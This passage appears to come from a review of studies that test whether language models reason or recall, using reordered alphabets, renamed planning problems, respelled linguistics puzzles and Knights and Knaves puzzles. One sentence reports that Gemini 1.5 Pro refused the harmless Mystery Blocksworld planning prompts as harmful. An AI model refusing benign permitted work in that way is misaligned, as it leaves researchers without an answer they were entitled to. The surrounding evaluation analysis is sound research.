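Webb and colleagues also asked GPT-4 how far apart two letters of the reordered alphabet were, with distances ranging from two places back to two places forward. It was right only 10.8% of the time, below the 20% or more expected from guessing within that range. This seems inconsistent with GPT-4's near-perfect score on the comprehension checks, since a model that can name the next letter should recognise a distance of one. However, stating a distance requires the model to turn two letters into a number, whereas it can name a letter's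 neighbour by copying it from the list.

Solving an analogy also takes more than answering either question. The solver has to notice, without being told, that the example involves neighbouring letters, and then find the right neighbour for a different letter. The models Lewis and Mitchell tested had to do both at once, without writing out any working. A model that passes the comprehension check can carry out one step on request, but it may still fail when it must choose and combine several steps itself.

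Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024) tested counting more directly in *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?* They gave adults, children aged seven to nine, and four models short letter-string problems that used the Latin alphabet, the Greek alphabet or a list of symbols. The table shows percentage accuracy.

| Group or model | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
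| Adults | 88 | 91 | 89 |
| Children | 62 | 66 | 67 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 63 | 48 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79 | 74 | 27 |
| Claude 3.5 | 68 | 62 | 46 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60 | 39 | 14 |

The researchers also asked each model to name the letters or symbols one and two places before and after a given one. All the models did worse at two places than at one, so difficulty in finding positions probably contributed to their errors on some analogies. But it does not explain the whole drop in scores. Claude 3.5 found neighbours about equally well in all three lists, yet its analogy score was 22 points lower with symbols than with Latin letters. GPT-4o's analogy score was also 22 points lower in the Greek alphabet than in the Latin one, although it was good at finding neighbours in Greek. Stevenson and colleagues limited each answer to ten tokens, so, as in Lewis and Mitchell's study, the models could not write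 out their working.

*Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 70B became less accurate the further an alphabet departed from the ordinary order. Both reliance on the familiar order and difficulty counting along a list would predict this gradual decline. Counting should be equally hard however many letters have moved, but when only a few have moved, many problems contain none of them, and a model can solve those from the ordinary alphabet without counting. Comparing problems with and without moved letters within the same alphabet would be more informative. The researchers also looked for an internal representation of "next" that the model used across alphabets and did not find one, though they caution that differences between the prompts could explain this.

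Models can also fail on variants that involve no extra counting. Lewis and Mitchell tested digit matrices, which are three-by-three grids of digits with one entry missing. Webb, Holyoak and Lu had devised these for their original study, and de Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025) confirmed the matrix results with another model in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, a replication with the same main title. When Lewis and Mitchell moved the missing entry from the bottom right corner to a random position, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81.0% to 47.7%, while people's rose slightly from 71.5% to 77.1%. GPT-4 could identify the gap's position in all nine positions of a simple grid. Replacing the digits with symbols barely affected its accuracy, so the unfamiliar position of the gap evidently mattered more than the unfamiliar symbols. But when the gap is in the middle, the model can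 no longer answer by simply continuing the text, so this variant, too, may have added an auxiliary demand.

### Does code remove a demand or change the task?

In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) borrow the idea of task demands from research on children, who may fail a test because they misunderstood the question or forgot part of it. They distinguish these demands from the difficulty of the skill being tested. For example, larger numbers make the arithmetic itself harder, while putting the same sums into a story adds a demand that has little to do with arithmetic.

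They tested 13 models on the digit matrices, first by having each model write the answer and separately by comparing the probabilities it assigned to a list of possible answers. Models generally did better with the list, especially smaller ones. Choosing from a list makes lucky guesses more likely, which may account for some of the advantage. Still, the result suggests that an auxiliary demand can exaggerate the difference between a weak model and a strong one, because it lowers the weak model's score more.

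Whether running code removes such a demand depends on how the model uses it. In one of the preprint's examples, q a h v becomes q a h m, and the question is what k w b f becomes. GPT-4 wrote a program that replaced each letter with its position, counting from 0. The example became

12 13 14 15 → 12 13 14 17,

and the question became 3 4 5 6. GPT-4 added two to the last number and converted the result back into letters, giving k w b t.

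The program turned an unfamiliar letter problem into a familiar number problem, which undoes the change that was supposed to make the test informative. Webb and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that people also solve new problems by restating them in familiar terms, and that GPT-4 did so without being told to. Lewis and Mitchell answer that arithmetic on positions goes against the purpose of letter-string problems, which Hofstadter and Mitchell designed to avoid such operations.

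The disagreement is largely about which construct the test should measure. Lewis and Mitchell meant to test whether a solver can apply "next" in an order it has never practised. Finding the next letter is part of that ability, and code does that part for the model. If the test is instead meant to measure whether a solver sees that two changes are of the same kind, finding positions is an auxiliary demand and code is a reasonable aid, like a calculator in an algebra test.

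GPT-4's program would work for any ordered list, so it counts as reasoning in the sense of steps that carry over to new settings. But GPT-4 used a programming tool to get its score. The score does not show that GPT-3, which had no tool, solved the original problems by a method that would work with a new alphabet.

### The 2026 test

In *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) gave five newer models the same six types of problem in a reordered alphabet. Each model answered 600 problems at each interval. They do not mention giving any model code tools. The table shows percentage accuracy.

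| Model | Interval one | Interval two |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.17 | 97.33 |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.50 | 85.33 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.67 | 76.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.33 | 62.67 |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.67 | 29.50 |

The people in Webb and colleagues' study averaged 51.5% at interval two, and four of the five models scored higher. These people had at most ten minutes for six problems, and Hodel and West's students did well on problems of the same kind, so 51.5% should not be taken as the best people can do.

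Models again did poorly at repairing a sequence. At interval two, Qwen3.8 got 3% of these problems right and GLM-5.3 got 7%, although Qwen3.8 averaged about 75% on the other five types. Long and colleagues accepted only the expected answer. All ten of GPT-4's wrong answers to this type at interval two had followed another valid rule, so the newer models may also have chosen a different rule rather than failed to find one.

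A more serious problem is that all the items use one alphabet. Long and colleagues do not print it, but they say their benchmark comes from Webb and colleagues, who took their alphabet from Hodel and West. It is therefore almost certainly the alphabet that begins x y l k, which has been public since 2023. The only other alphabet in Webb and colleagues' study is a control they made, which they published in 2024. They also put their problem sets and GPT-4's complete answers, including the code, online.

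The developers of the five models may thus have trained them on the alphabet, the problems and even worked solutions, so the test cannot be assumed to be unfamiliar. This does not show that any model recalled an answer. GPT-5.4 scored 89.33% at interval one with low reasoning effort and 99.17% with high effort, which suggests that it worked out at least some answers. GLM-5.3 did about half as well on the interval-two problems as on the interval-one problems, even though the interval-two problems had been public for longer. This is also evidence against widespread recall of answers.

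Using a new alphabet for every problem would have avoided this doubt, and a program could easily generate them, since there are about 4 × 10²⁶ ways to order 26 letters. Webb and colleagues had taken this precaution on a small scale with a control alphabet, in which GPT-4 with code did about equally well. Without code, an older version of GPT-4, whose training data ended before Hodel and West posted their problems, scored about the same as the newer version. Long and colleagues acknowledge the single alphabet as a limitation and recommend testing others.

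### Separating familiarity from counting

Reordering the alphabet makes the problems less familiar and also forces the solver to find letters in a list instead of relying on a memorized order. Either change, or both together, could cause an accuracy drop of any size. Using new alphabets would rule out recall of specific problems, but it would not separate these two causes, because every new alphabet introduces both changes.

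Researchers could separate these causes by also testing larger intervals in the ordinary alphabet, which make letters harder to find. Few people can say offhand which letter comes seven places after k, and a model trained on many copies of the alphabet may not produce the right answer either. If its accuracy fell as much with such intervals as it does in a reordered alphabet, difficulty finding positions would be the more likely cause. Hodel and West tested GPT-3 on a milder version, an interval of two in the ordinary alphabet, and their results suggest that it already had trouble finding positions.

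The opposite test keeps the new order but makes letters easy to find, for instance by printing each letter's position number next to it. If accuracy recovered without code, counting would probably have been the obstacle. But the printed numbers would also let a model treat the problem as a number sequence, so the objection to code would apply too. Problems that don't depend on letter order avoid that objection. When Stevenson and colleagues tested the rule of repeating a letter on its own, the models applied it easily to Greek letters and symbols. Unfamiliar characters alone therefore caused little difficulty, and the models had trouble using an unfamiliar order.

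## Planning problems with the meaningful names removed

Reordering the alphabet may make letter-string problems harder as well as less familiar. In planning problems, by contrast, researchers can change the names without changing the logic.

A planning problem describes a starting situation, a goal and the permitted actions, and the solver must find a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. In Blocksworld, the best-known kind, a hand rearranges blocks on a table. It can pick up a block from the table, put a block down on the table, stack one block on another or unstack one from another. It holds one block at a time and can take only clear blocks, meaning those with nothing on top of them.

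### One problem in two vocabularies

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) provides a large set of generated planning problems that includes Blocksworld and a renamed version called Mystery Blocksworld. The table shows one of the short problems in both versions.

| | Ordinary names | Renamed |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The blue block is on the orange block. The red, orange and yellow blocks are on the table. The red, blue and yellow blocks are clear. The hand is empty. | Object b craves object c. Planet a, planet c, planet d. Province a, province b, province d. Harmony. |
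| Goal | The orange block is on the blue block. | Object c craves object b. |
| Step 1 | Unstack blue from orange | Feast b from c |
| Step 2 | Put down blue | Succumb b |
| Step 3 | Pick up orange | Attack c |
| Step 4 | Stack orange on blue | Overcome c from b |

The renamed prompt defines each action by the facts it requires and the facts it changes. For instance, the solver can "attack" an object only if "province" and "planet" are true of it and "harmony" holds. The action makes all three false and makes "pain" true of the object. In ordinary Blocksworld, "pain" means that the hand is holding the object.

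A classical planner is a program that searches for a plan using only the formal rules. It treats names as arbitrary labels, so the two versions are the same problem for the planner. Another program checks each answer by carrying out the steps and accepts any plan that works.

### The early results

In tests from 2023, GPT-4 solved 34.3% of 600 Blocksworld problems with ordinary names, 4.3% when the names were replaced with misleading words such as "attack", and 2% when they were replaced with random strings. Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that its success with ordinary names was "more likely due to pattern matching rather than reasoning", because changing the names should not have affected reasoning. They also found that GPT-4 was not reliably better at problems with short solutions, although a solver working through the steps should be.

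*On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) adds a preliminary human baseline of 78% with ordinary names. It also reports that when the example plan in the prompt was changed, a version of GPT-3 failed on many problems it had previously solved. Some of these failures were to be expected, since the researchers retested only problems the model had solved the first time.

The drop after renaming shows that GPT-4 depended on the names. They may have prompted the model to reproduce stored plans, which would fit the term "pattern matching" well. They may also have helped it keep track of what each action does, much as a realistic rule about drinking age helps people with the Wason card task, and the term doesn't fit that explanation well.

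In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) gave GPT-4 the key for translating Mystery Blocksworld back into Blocksworld. Language models are good at translation, so a model that could combine translating with planning should have closed most of the gap between its scores on the two versions. GPT-4 reached only 10%, so not knowing what the words stood for was not its only difficulty. It still had to translate the problem, plan, and translate the plan back, and testing these steps separately would have shown which of them went wrong.

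The same study tested o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, a week after its release. The model solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems, 52.8% of the Mystery problems and 37.3% of the problems that used random strings as names. Valmeekam and colleagues added the random-string version in case the Mystery vocabulary, which had been public for some time, had reached the training data. But they also used a more formal prompt for that version, so the fall from 52.8% to 37.3% may not be due to the names alone. With random strings, o1-preview also wrongly declared 11.5% of solvable problems impossible, which it never did with ordinary names.

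o1-preview kept a good part of its accuracy after the renaming, which is evidence of some reasoning by the standard applied to GPT-4. The researchers accepted this and described o1 as an approximate reasoner, whereas they considered earlier models approximate retrievers.

### Newer models and much larger problems

*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025, updated in 2026 with newer models) is the most thorough renaming study so far. It has 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains, or kinds of planning problem, from a 2023 competition for planning programs. Its Blocksworld tasks have up to 477 blocks, and some plans run to more than 1,000 steps, compared with at most five blocks and 16 steps in PlanBench's Blocksworld problems.

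Each model received the formal rules, the task, and two worked examples from other domains. It had one attempt per task and no tools, and a task counted as solved only if a checking program confirmed the plan. In the renamed version, random strings replaced the names of all actions, properties and objects. Three classical planners had 30 minutes per task, and the table includes the best one.

| Model or planner | Solved with ordinary names | Solved when renamed |
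|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

These results overturn the earlier conclusion as a general claim about language models. GPT-4.1 solved nothing without the names, as expected of a model that relied on them completely, but Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 14 of 245 tasks. Even that loss might be partly chance, since a difference of a dozen tasks would be unremarkable if a model's successes on the two versions were independent. Comparing the versions task by task would reduce this uncertainty. GPT-5 lost 53 tasks and DeepSeek-R1 lost 64, which is too many to explain by chance.

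In some domains, some models solved more tasks after the renaming. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 30 to 34 tasks in Transport, which involves delivering packages by vehicle. Gemini 3 Pro rose from 35 to 39 in Blocksworld, and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 31 to 41 in Spanner, where an agent collects spanners to tighten nuts. Removing meaningful names probably doesn't make a task easier, so these increases indicate how much scores vary for other reasons.

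Accuracy also understates how much harder renaming made the tasks for Gemini 3.1 Pro, because the model wrote substantially more reasoning for the renamed versions. It sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens, which may have caused some of the failures.

Solving more tasks than a classical planner does not show that a model is better at finding plans in an unfamiliar domain. The planner starts from the rules alone, while the model may already know a good method for the domain. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the goal from scratch. This method always works if the plan can be any length, and it requires almost no search. It counts as reasoning in the sense used here because the steps work for any arrangement of blocks, but a high Blocksworld score may mostly reflect accurate execution of a long routine.

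### Recognizing a disguised problem

A solver may still recognize a problem after renaming, which is meant to make it unfamiliar. Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning on the renamed tasks and found that it often identified the domain from its structure. For example, it recognized Sokoban, a well-known computer game about pushing boxes, from a grid on which an agent pushes things around. It consistently identified four of the eight domains and never identified the other four.

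| Domain | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Recognized by Gemini** | | | |
| Blocksworld | 34 → 31 | 21 → 12 | 19 → 3 |
| Floortile (painting floor tiles) | 25 → 18 | 10 → 3 | 5 → 0 |
| Sokoban | 15 → 14 | 15 → 7 | 10 → 0 |
| Transport | 30 → 34 | 27 → 21 | 16 → 9 |
| Total | 104 → 97 | 73 → 43 | 50 → 12 |
| **Not recognized by Gemini** | | | |
| Childsnack (serving sandwiches) | 44 → 40 | 38 → 33 | 33 → 28 |
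| Miconic (running a lift) | 36 → 35 | 35 → 28 | 27 → 14 |
| Rovers (exploring a planet) | 16 → 15 | 14 → 10 | 9 → 5 |
| Spanner | 45 → 44 | 45 → 38 | 38 → 34 |
| Total | 141 → 134 | 132 → 109 | 107 → 81 |

Gemini's count fell by seven in each group, from 141 to 134 in the four domains it did not recognize. That drop should have been much larger if Gemini had depended on recognizing the domain. Corrêa and colleagues conclude that recalling domains cannot explain all of its ability, and the results support that conclusion.

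Recognition may still have made a difference. When the names were removed, GPT-5 lost 41% of its solved tasks in the four domains that Gemini recognized and 17% in the others, while DeepSeek-R1 lost 76% and 24%. Ordinary names evidently matter more in those four domains. Gemini may have avoided similar losses there because it recognized the domains and could use what it knew about them, or because it is better at following rules with meaningless names. The counts cannot distinguish between these explanations because only Gemini's reasoning was checked for recognition.

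A model could also use a familiar method without naming the domain, and all eight domains have been public for years. New names and new tasks rule out recall of particular items, but they don't change the domain's rules, so a researcher who wants to remove task familiarity has to invent new rules.

### Changing the names a few at a time

In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) renamed a growing share of the actions and properties in the same 40 Blocksworld problems. They tested Qwen 2.5-72B, an open-weight model from 2024, and checked its plans by simulating them.

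| Share of names replaced | Valid plans | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 67.5% | 52.0 to 79.9% |
| 25% | 62.5% | 47.0 to 75.8% |
| 50% | 47.5% | 32.9 to 62.5% |
| 75% | 37.5% | 24.2 to 53.0% |
| 100% | 40.0% | 26.3 to 55.4% |

The number of valid plans fell from 27 at the first level to 16 at the last. Removing the names gradually could in principle show whether a few remaining names are enough for a model to recognize the domain. If they are, accuracy should stay about the same until nearly all the names are gone. With 40 problems, the differences between neighbouring levels are too uncertain to tell.

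The choice of problems mattered at least as much as the names. In a separate comparison that used different problems for each version, the same model solved 30% of the problems with ordinary names and 35% of the renamed ones. Anyone who ran only that comparison would have concluded that renaming has no effect. Using the same problems at every level, as in the main experiment, avoids this mistake.

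Debnath and colleagues attribute the whole drop to how easily the model could interpret the names, since nothing else about the problems changed. The model never declined to answer, and the extra failures came from malformed actions and actions the rules did not allow at that point. An action that breaks the rules suggests the model lost track of the situation, while a malformed one may only mean it miscopied a strange word.

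### Does renaming add difficulty of its own?

The two versions of a problem are equally hard for a classical planner, but they may not be for a solver that reads the problem as text. Several features of renamed problems could lower a model's score even if it reasons well.

The new names can themselves be hard for a model to handle. *Large Language Models are In-Context Semantic Reasoners rather than Symbolic Reasoners* (2023) replaced the relations in a set of logic problems with strings of four to eight random letters or with short labels such as "r1". Both are meaningless, but ChatGPT did better with the short labels. The researchers attribute this to tokenization, which breaks a random string into fragments. Models trained on SimpleLogic-style problems had similar trouble with symbols they had never seen. Short, distinct labels would remove the meaning while adding less difficulty.

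Misleading words can also cause refusals. Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to answer the Mystery Blocksworld prompts on the grounds that doing so would be harmful, so Valmeekam and colleagues could not report a score for it. Counting those refusals as failures to plan would have introduced construct-irrelevant variance.

Names may also contain useful facts. In PlanBench's Logistics problems, "location_1_0" is a place in city 1. The formal description states this separately, so a planner loses nothing when a random string replaces the name, but a reader has to look the fact up each time. The prompts can also differ in more than their names. PlanBench explains ordinary Blocksworld in everyday sentences about a hand and a table, but explains Mystery Blocksworld in lists of facts that become true or false.

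Testing people on both versions of the same problems would give a useful estimate of this added difficulty. The 78% baseline can't provide one because it covers only the version with ordinary names. A set of language puzzles comes closer to such a comparison.

### Respelled language puzzles

In a linguistics olympiad, school pupils use a few translated examples to work out the rules of a language they don't know. The puzzles require no knowledge of the language, but a model may have learned some of it in training. In *LingOly-TOO*, Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2026) respelled 82 puzzles from the UK competition to try to make this knowledge useless.

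Shuffling the letters would not have worked, because many puzzles depend on how sounds are related. For example, the Turkish ending that means "without" is -siz after e or i, -suz after o or u, -süz after ö or ü, and -sız after a or ı. A respelling may swap the pair e and i with the pair o and u, but if it splits a pair, the pattern becomes much harder to find. Experts therefore wrote separate rules for each puzzle, and a program used them to produce up to six respelled versions. Two medallists from the international olympiad checked a sample and confirmed that the puzzles could still be solved by the same reasoning.

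The top score among the 15 models was about 59% on the original puzzles and at most 48% on the respelled ones, where GPT-5 scored highest. Reasoning helped on the respelled puzzles, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 44% with extended thinking and 30% without it.

Khouja and colleagues also scored each question by the model's worst result across its six versions, which lowered GPT-5's score to 29%. They take this as a sign of brittle reasoning, but the measure is strict. On single-part questions, a solver that got 90% of versions right and made its mistakes at random would score only 53%, because it would have to get all six versions of a question right.

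### What respelling removed

The drop could come from losing stored answers, losing knowledge of the language, or having to work with awkward new spelling. Khouja and colleagues tested each explanation.

As a check for memorized answers, four models attempted five puzzles from the 2025 competition before anyone had published them online. Scores still fell, for example from 25% to 20% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking and from 16% to 9% for GPT-4o. Five puzzles is a small sample, but the models had never seen them, so memorized answers cannot explain the drop.

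One test of whether models already knew the languages was to remove the information needed to solve the puzzles. GPT-4o still got 8% of the answers right in the original spelling, compared with 2% when the puzzles were respelled. In one case it translated an English sentence into correct Welsh. Respelling also lowered scores more for widely spoken languages, at least on the harder puzzles. This may be partly because scores in those languages start higher and have more room to drop. Still, awkward spelling alone would not explain how a model answers questions whose clues are missing.

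A randomized trial measured the effect of the respelling itself on 172 monolingual English speakers with a degree. Each person had up to 45 minutes for one of six fairly easy puzzles, either in the original spelling or respelled. The average score was 21.7% on the originals and 16.0% on the respelled versions. After adjusting for which puzzle each person received, the estimated loss was 5.8 percentage points, with a margin of error from about zero to 12. The participants almost certainly didn't know the languages, which included Warlpiri and Umbrian, so any real loss reflects added difficulty rather than lost access to prior knowledge.

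It is less clear how much the models lost on the same six puzzles. The paper's appendix gives an average drop from 27.8% to 15.0%, while its main text gives one from 45% to 37%, perhaps because the two averages cover different models. The main text also reports that reasoning models lost about as much as people did. People lost about a quarter of their original score, and models lost either about a fifth or nearly half of theirs. The human trial is therefore a good reason not to attribute the whole drop to lost knowledge, but it is too imprecise to show how much to subtract.

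A further experiment tested the effect of tokenization. The language model Aya-23-35B scored 8.7% on the original puzzles and 5.0% on the respelled ones. Putting a dash between all the letters, so that the model read them one by one, did not raise either score. Khouja and colleagues take this as evidence that tokenization alone does not explain the drop. However, the scores with dashes were 5.1% and 4.5%, so the gap between the versions shrank from 3.7 points to 0.6. Familiar chunks of text apparently helped with the originals, either because they are easier to process or because they let the model recognize words. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, and a model that scores below 10% is poorly suited to testing them.

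### Puzzles with a clue missing

Researchers can also test for prior knowledge by keeping the original spelling and deleting a clue. In one olympiad puzzle about Pali, an ancient Indian language, only one example contains the word "hoti", meaning "is". Without that example, two of the questions can't be answered from the puzzle alone. A model that still answers them correctly must be getting the word from somewhere else. The design resembles Jacoby's exclusion test in that it removes one way of reaching the right answer and counts the correct answers that remain.

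Majmudar and Filatova (2026), in *Load-Bearing Context*, applied this to 53 puzzles. They made one version of each puzzle by deleting the example that the most questions depended on, judging by words that appeared nowhere else, and another by deleting a random example. They told three models to use only the information provided and to answer "N/A" when it was insufficient.

After the targeted deletion, average scores fell from 42.5% to 40.6% for GPT-5.4, from 31.3% to 29.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and from 73.0% to 66.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. Most questions in each puzzle still had all their clues, so small changes were expected. The lack of abstentions is more informative, because 46 of the 53 puzzles had lost a word that some question needed. The deletion led Claude to abstain on 11 of those 46, Gemini on two and GPT-5.4 on none. Claude abstained almost as often after random deletions, so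 its abstentions did not reliably indicate that a needed word was missing.

In 21 puzzles, Gemini judged a shortened version unsolvable but scored at least as well on it as on the original. Majmudar and Filatova suggest recall from training as one possible explanation but don't claim it as the cause. Fourteen were ties, which could easily occur if the model had already missed the affected question in the original. The score rose in the other seven, including from 70% to 90% on a Cherokee puzzle. Recall doesn't explain a rise, since a stored answer would have been just as available for the full puzzle. Each model answered each version only once, so ordinary variation between attempts is a more likely cause.

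Some of the deleted words may also have been recoverable. The method treats a word as lost if that exact form appears nowhere else, but in many languages a solver can rebuild it from a stem in one example and an ending in another. The study would count this good reasoning as success without the necessary information.

Scoring only the questions that lost their clue would give a clearer result, especially if researchers used both the original and respelled puzzles. A solver relying on knowledge of Pali could produce "hoti" in the original spelling but not in a new one, whereas a solver who rebuilds the word from its parts should succeed with both spellings. Researchers would also need newly written puzzles in the same languages to separate knowledge of the language from recall of the published answers.

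## Knights and Knaves puzzles and a score for memorization

With olympiad puzzles, researchers can only estimate what a commercial model has already seen. A program can generate Knights and Knaves puzzles in large numbers, so researchers can train a model on some and hold others back. The logician Raymond Smullyan popularized these puzzles, which are set on an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. The solver has to work out who is which from what the islanders say.

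### A two-person puzzle

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, give this example, here in slightly simpler words:

- Oliver: "I am a knight, but Jacob is a knave."
- Jacob: "Oliver and I are the same kind."

There are four possibilities, and only one of them fits both statements.

| Oliver | Jacob | Oliver's statement | Jacob's statement | Consistent? |
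|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Knight | False | True | No, Oliver would be a lying knight |
| Knight | Knave | True | False | Yes |
| Knave | Knight | False | False | No, Jacob would be a lying knight |
| Knave | Knave | False | True | No, Jacob would be a truthful knave |

To write this in logical form, let O stand for "Oliver is a knight" and J for "Jacob is a knight". An islander is a knight exactly when his statement is true, so the puzzle becomes

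(O ⇔ (O ∧ ¬J)) ∧ (J ⇔ (O ⇔ J)),

where ⇔ means "if and only if", ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". Jacob's statement becomes O ⇔ J because it is true when both are knights or neither is. Each further person adds one more clause and doubles the number of possibilities, so eight people give 256. People usually don't check them all. They suppose that someone is a knight, follow the consequences and go back if they reach a contradiction. Mondorf and Plank, in *Liar, Liar, Logical Mire*, call this suppositional reasoning, which is a narrower construct than reasoning in general.

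Xie and colleagues wrote a program that draws a random statement for each person, tries every combination of knights and knaves, and keeps the puzzle only if exactly one combination fits the statements. It then adds names and everyday phrasing. With eight people, there are about 10²⁴ possible puzzles. There are so few two-person puzzles that the researchers used only 200 for training, compared with 1,000 for every other size.

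The program also makes six kinds of variant, two of which change the logic and four only the wording.

| Change | Oliver and Jacob's puzzle | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| One detail of a statement | Oliver says that he and Jacob are both knights | Both are knights |
| A whole statement | Oliver says that if he is a knight, so is Jacob | Both are knights |
| Unusual names | The two become, say, Caspian and Lysander | Same roles |
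| New role names | Knights and knaves become, say, saints and sinners | Same roles, new names |
| Order | Jacob speaks first | Same |
| Swapped roles | Knaves tell the truth, knights lie, and the two words trade places throughout | Oliver is a knave, Jacob is a knight |

When the program changes a puzzle's logic, it searches for a variant with a single solution that differs from the original solution. A model that repeats the memorized answer will therefore get the variant wrong.

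### The LiMem score

A student who has memorized the answers to practice problems does well on those problems but fails when they change slightly. Xie and colleagues built their memorization score, LiMem, on this idea:

LiMem = Acc × (1 − CR).

Acc is the share of the original puzzles that the model solves. CR, the consistency ratio, is the share of those that it still solves after a change. Suppose a model solves 90 of 100 puzzles and still solves 54 of those 90 after the change. Then CR is 54/90 = 0.6, and LiMem is 0.9 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.36. LiMem is also the share of all the puzzles that the model solved only in their original form, (90 − 54)/100.

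A model that solves no puzzles has a LiMem score of zero, so a low score is a sign of reasoning only if accuracy is high. A high score is not direct evidence of stored text, because LiMem measures inconsistency, which can have other causes. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026), a guide for researchers, uses the word "memorization" only for near-exact reproduction of something the model has seen.

One of these causes is plain unreliability. Imagine a solver that recalls nothing and gets every puzzle right with probability q, whether it is an original or a variant and regardless of how it did on the other version. Acc and CR both equal q, so

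LiMem = q(1 − q).

A solver that gets each puzzle right with probability q has an expected score of q(1 − q), which is 0.09 when q is 90% and peaks at 0.25 when q is 50%. If some puzzles are harder than others, the expected score is the average of q(1 − q) over the puzzles, which still can't exceed 0.25. A solver with no memory of any puzzle can therefore look like a moderate memorizer.

Xie and colleagues found memorization scores of about 0.5 on eight-person puzzles from the training set. Unreliability alone can't produce scores that high, so the originals must have been easier for the models than the variants. This would happen if the models had memorized the originals, but also if the program that created the variants tends to make puzzles harder when it changes them.

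The puzzles held back for testing are more informative. The program generates and changes training and test puzzles in the same way, so harder variants should raise the LiMem score on both sets. Xie and colleagues found higher scores on the training puzzles, because the models generally solved more of them and lost a larger share after a change. The only systematic difference between the sets is that the model trained on one of them. Jacoby's team had the same kind of control when they chose which words people read. The difference in scores would be good evidence of memorization even if every score were below 0.25.

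LiMem also doesn't detect memorized answers to puzzles that the model can work out anyway. A model that had stored the answers to all its training puzzles, and could also work out half of them, would solve every original but only half the variants, and score 0.5. If it could work out every puzzle, it would score zero, even though it had stored just as many answers.

### Memorization and generalization rising together

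Xie and colleagues trained Llama3-8B, a small open-weight model, and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, using a separate copy for each puzzle size. They went through the training puzzles up to 50 times with Llama3-8B and five times with GPT-4o-mini. They trained some copies on the answers alone and others on worked steps as well. Excluding OpenAI's o1, the other models they tested solved at most 70% of two-person puzzles and 11% of eight-person ones without such training.

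GPT-4o-mini came close to solving all its training puzzles. As training went on, LiMem on the training puzzles rose, but accuracy on new puzzles rose too, and models failed a smaller share of the training puzzles they had solved when those puzzles were changed. LiMem can rise while models become more consistent because it multiplies accuracy on the original puzzles by the share of solved puzzles that the model fails after a change. For example, if accuracy goes from 40% to 100% while that share falls from 75% to 50%, LiMem rises from 0.30 to 0.50. The share of all puzzles that the model solves in both versions rises more, from 10% to 50%.

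Training on puzzles of one size also generally improved accuracy on all the other sizes, with larger gains on puzzles of up to six people. After training on 10,000 eight-person puzzles with answers only, GPT-4o-mini solved 52% of new eight-person puzzles, up from almost none, and about 90% of four- and five-person puzzles. Guessing would solve an eight-person puzzle once in 256 attempts, and with 10²⁴ possible puzzles, the model could not have been recalling the answers.

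It is less clear what the models had learned. All the puzzles came from one generator, and BERT got near-perfect scores on SimpleLogic without learning a general procedure when its problems also came from one generator. Xie and colleagues ask whether their models learned shortcut rules that solve only some puzzles. Testing the models on puzzles from a second generator that samples statements differently would be a better check for this than adding more characters to the puzzles.

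To show that the models had learned to reason, Xie and colleagues also trained them on wrong answers, made by flipping the roles of a randomly chosen number of people in every puzzle. Llama3-8B still improved on new puzzles, which it couldn't have done by recalling the answers. Xie and colleagues suggest that it learned from the roles that were still right. But if every number of flips was equally likely, 60% of the roles in the five-person answers were wrong, and the most common answer was the exact opposite of the right one. A model that learned these answers well should get worse. GPT-4o-mini, the more capable model, did not improve when all its five-person answers were wrong, and did worse on smaller puzzles. It improved only when at least half the answers were correct. Llama3-8B's gains may come partly from learning to state a clear conclusion, which the marking program requires, although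 the prompt in this test already contained a solved example.

The researchers also trained a probe on Llama3-8B's internal activity. After the model read a puzzle and a claim about one person's role, the probe classified the claim as true or false. Its accuracy was nearly perfect in the middle layers and much higher than before the model was trained on the puzzles. However, the researchers tested the probe on the same 400 claims they had fitted it to. Each layer of Llama3-8B produces about 4,000 numbers, enough for a classifier to separate 400 examples under almost any labelling. The comparison with the model before puzzle training makes the result more convincing, but testing the probe on new claims would have been better.

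Xie and colleagues also adapted LiMem to label single puzzles. They called a solved training puzzle "memorized" if the model failed on its variant and "reasoned" if the model solved the variant, then trained classifiers to predict the label. Classifiers that used the text of three-person puzzles or the models' responses scored between 0.63 and 0.79, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. These scores are hard to interpret because a solver that recalls nothing and succeeds half the time would have half its solved puzzles labelled "memorized". Testing the model on many variants of each puzzle would give a more reliable label.

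### When knights lie and knaves tell the truth

Swapping the roles had by far the largest effect. Accuracy on the swapped puzzles was nearly zero, and Llama3-8B's LiMem score on training puzzles was about 0.8. The logic stays the same, so the puzzle is no harder for a solver who takes in the new definitions.

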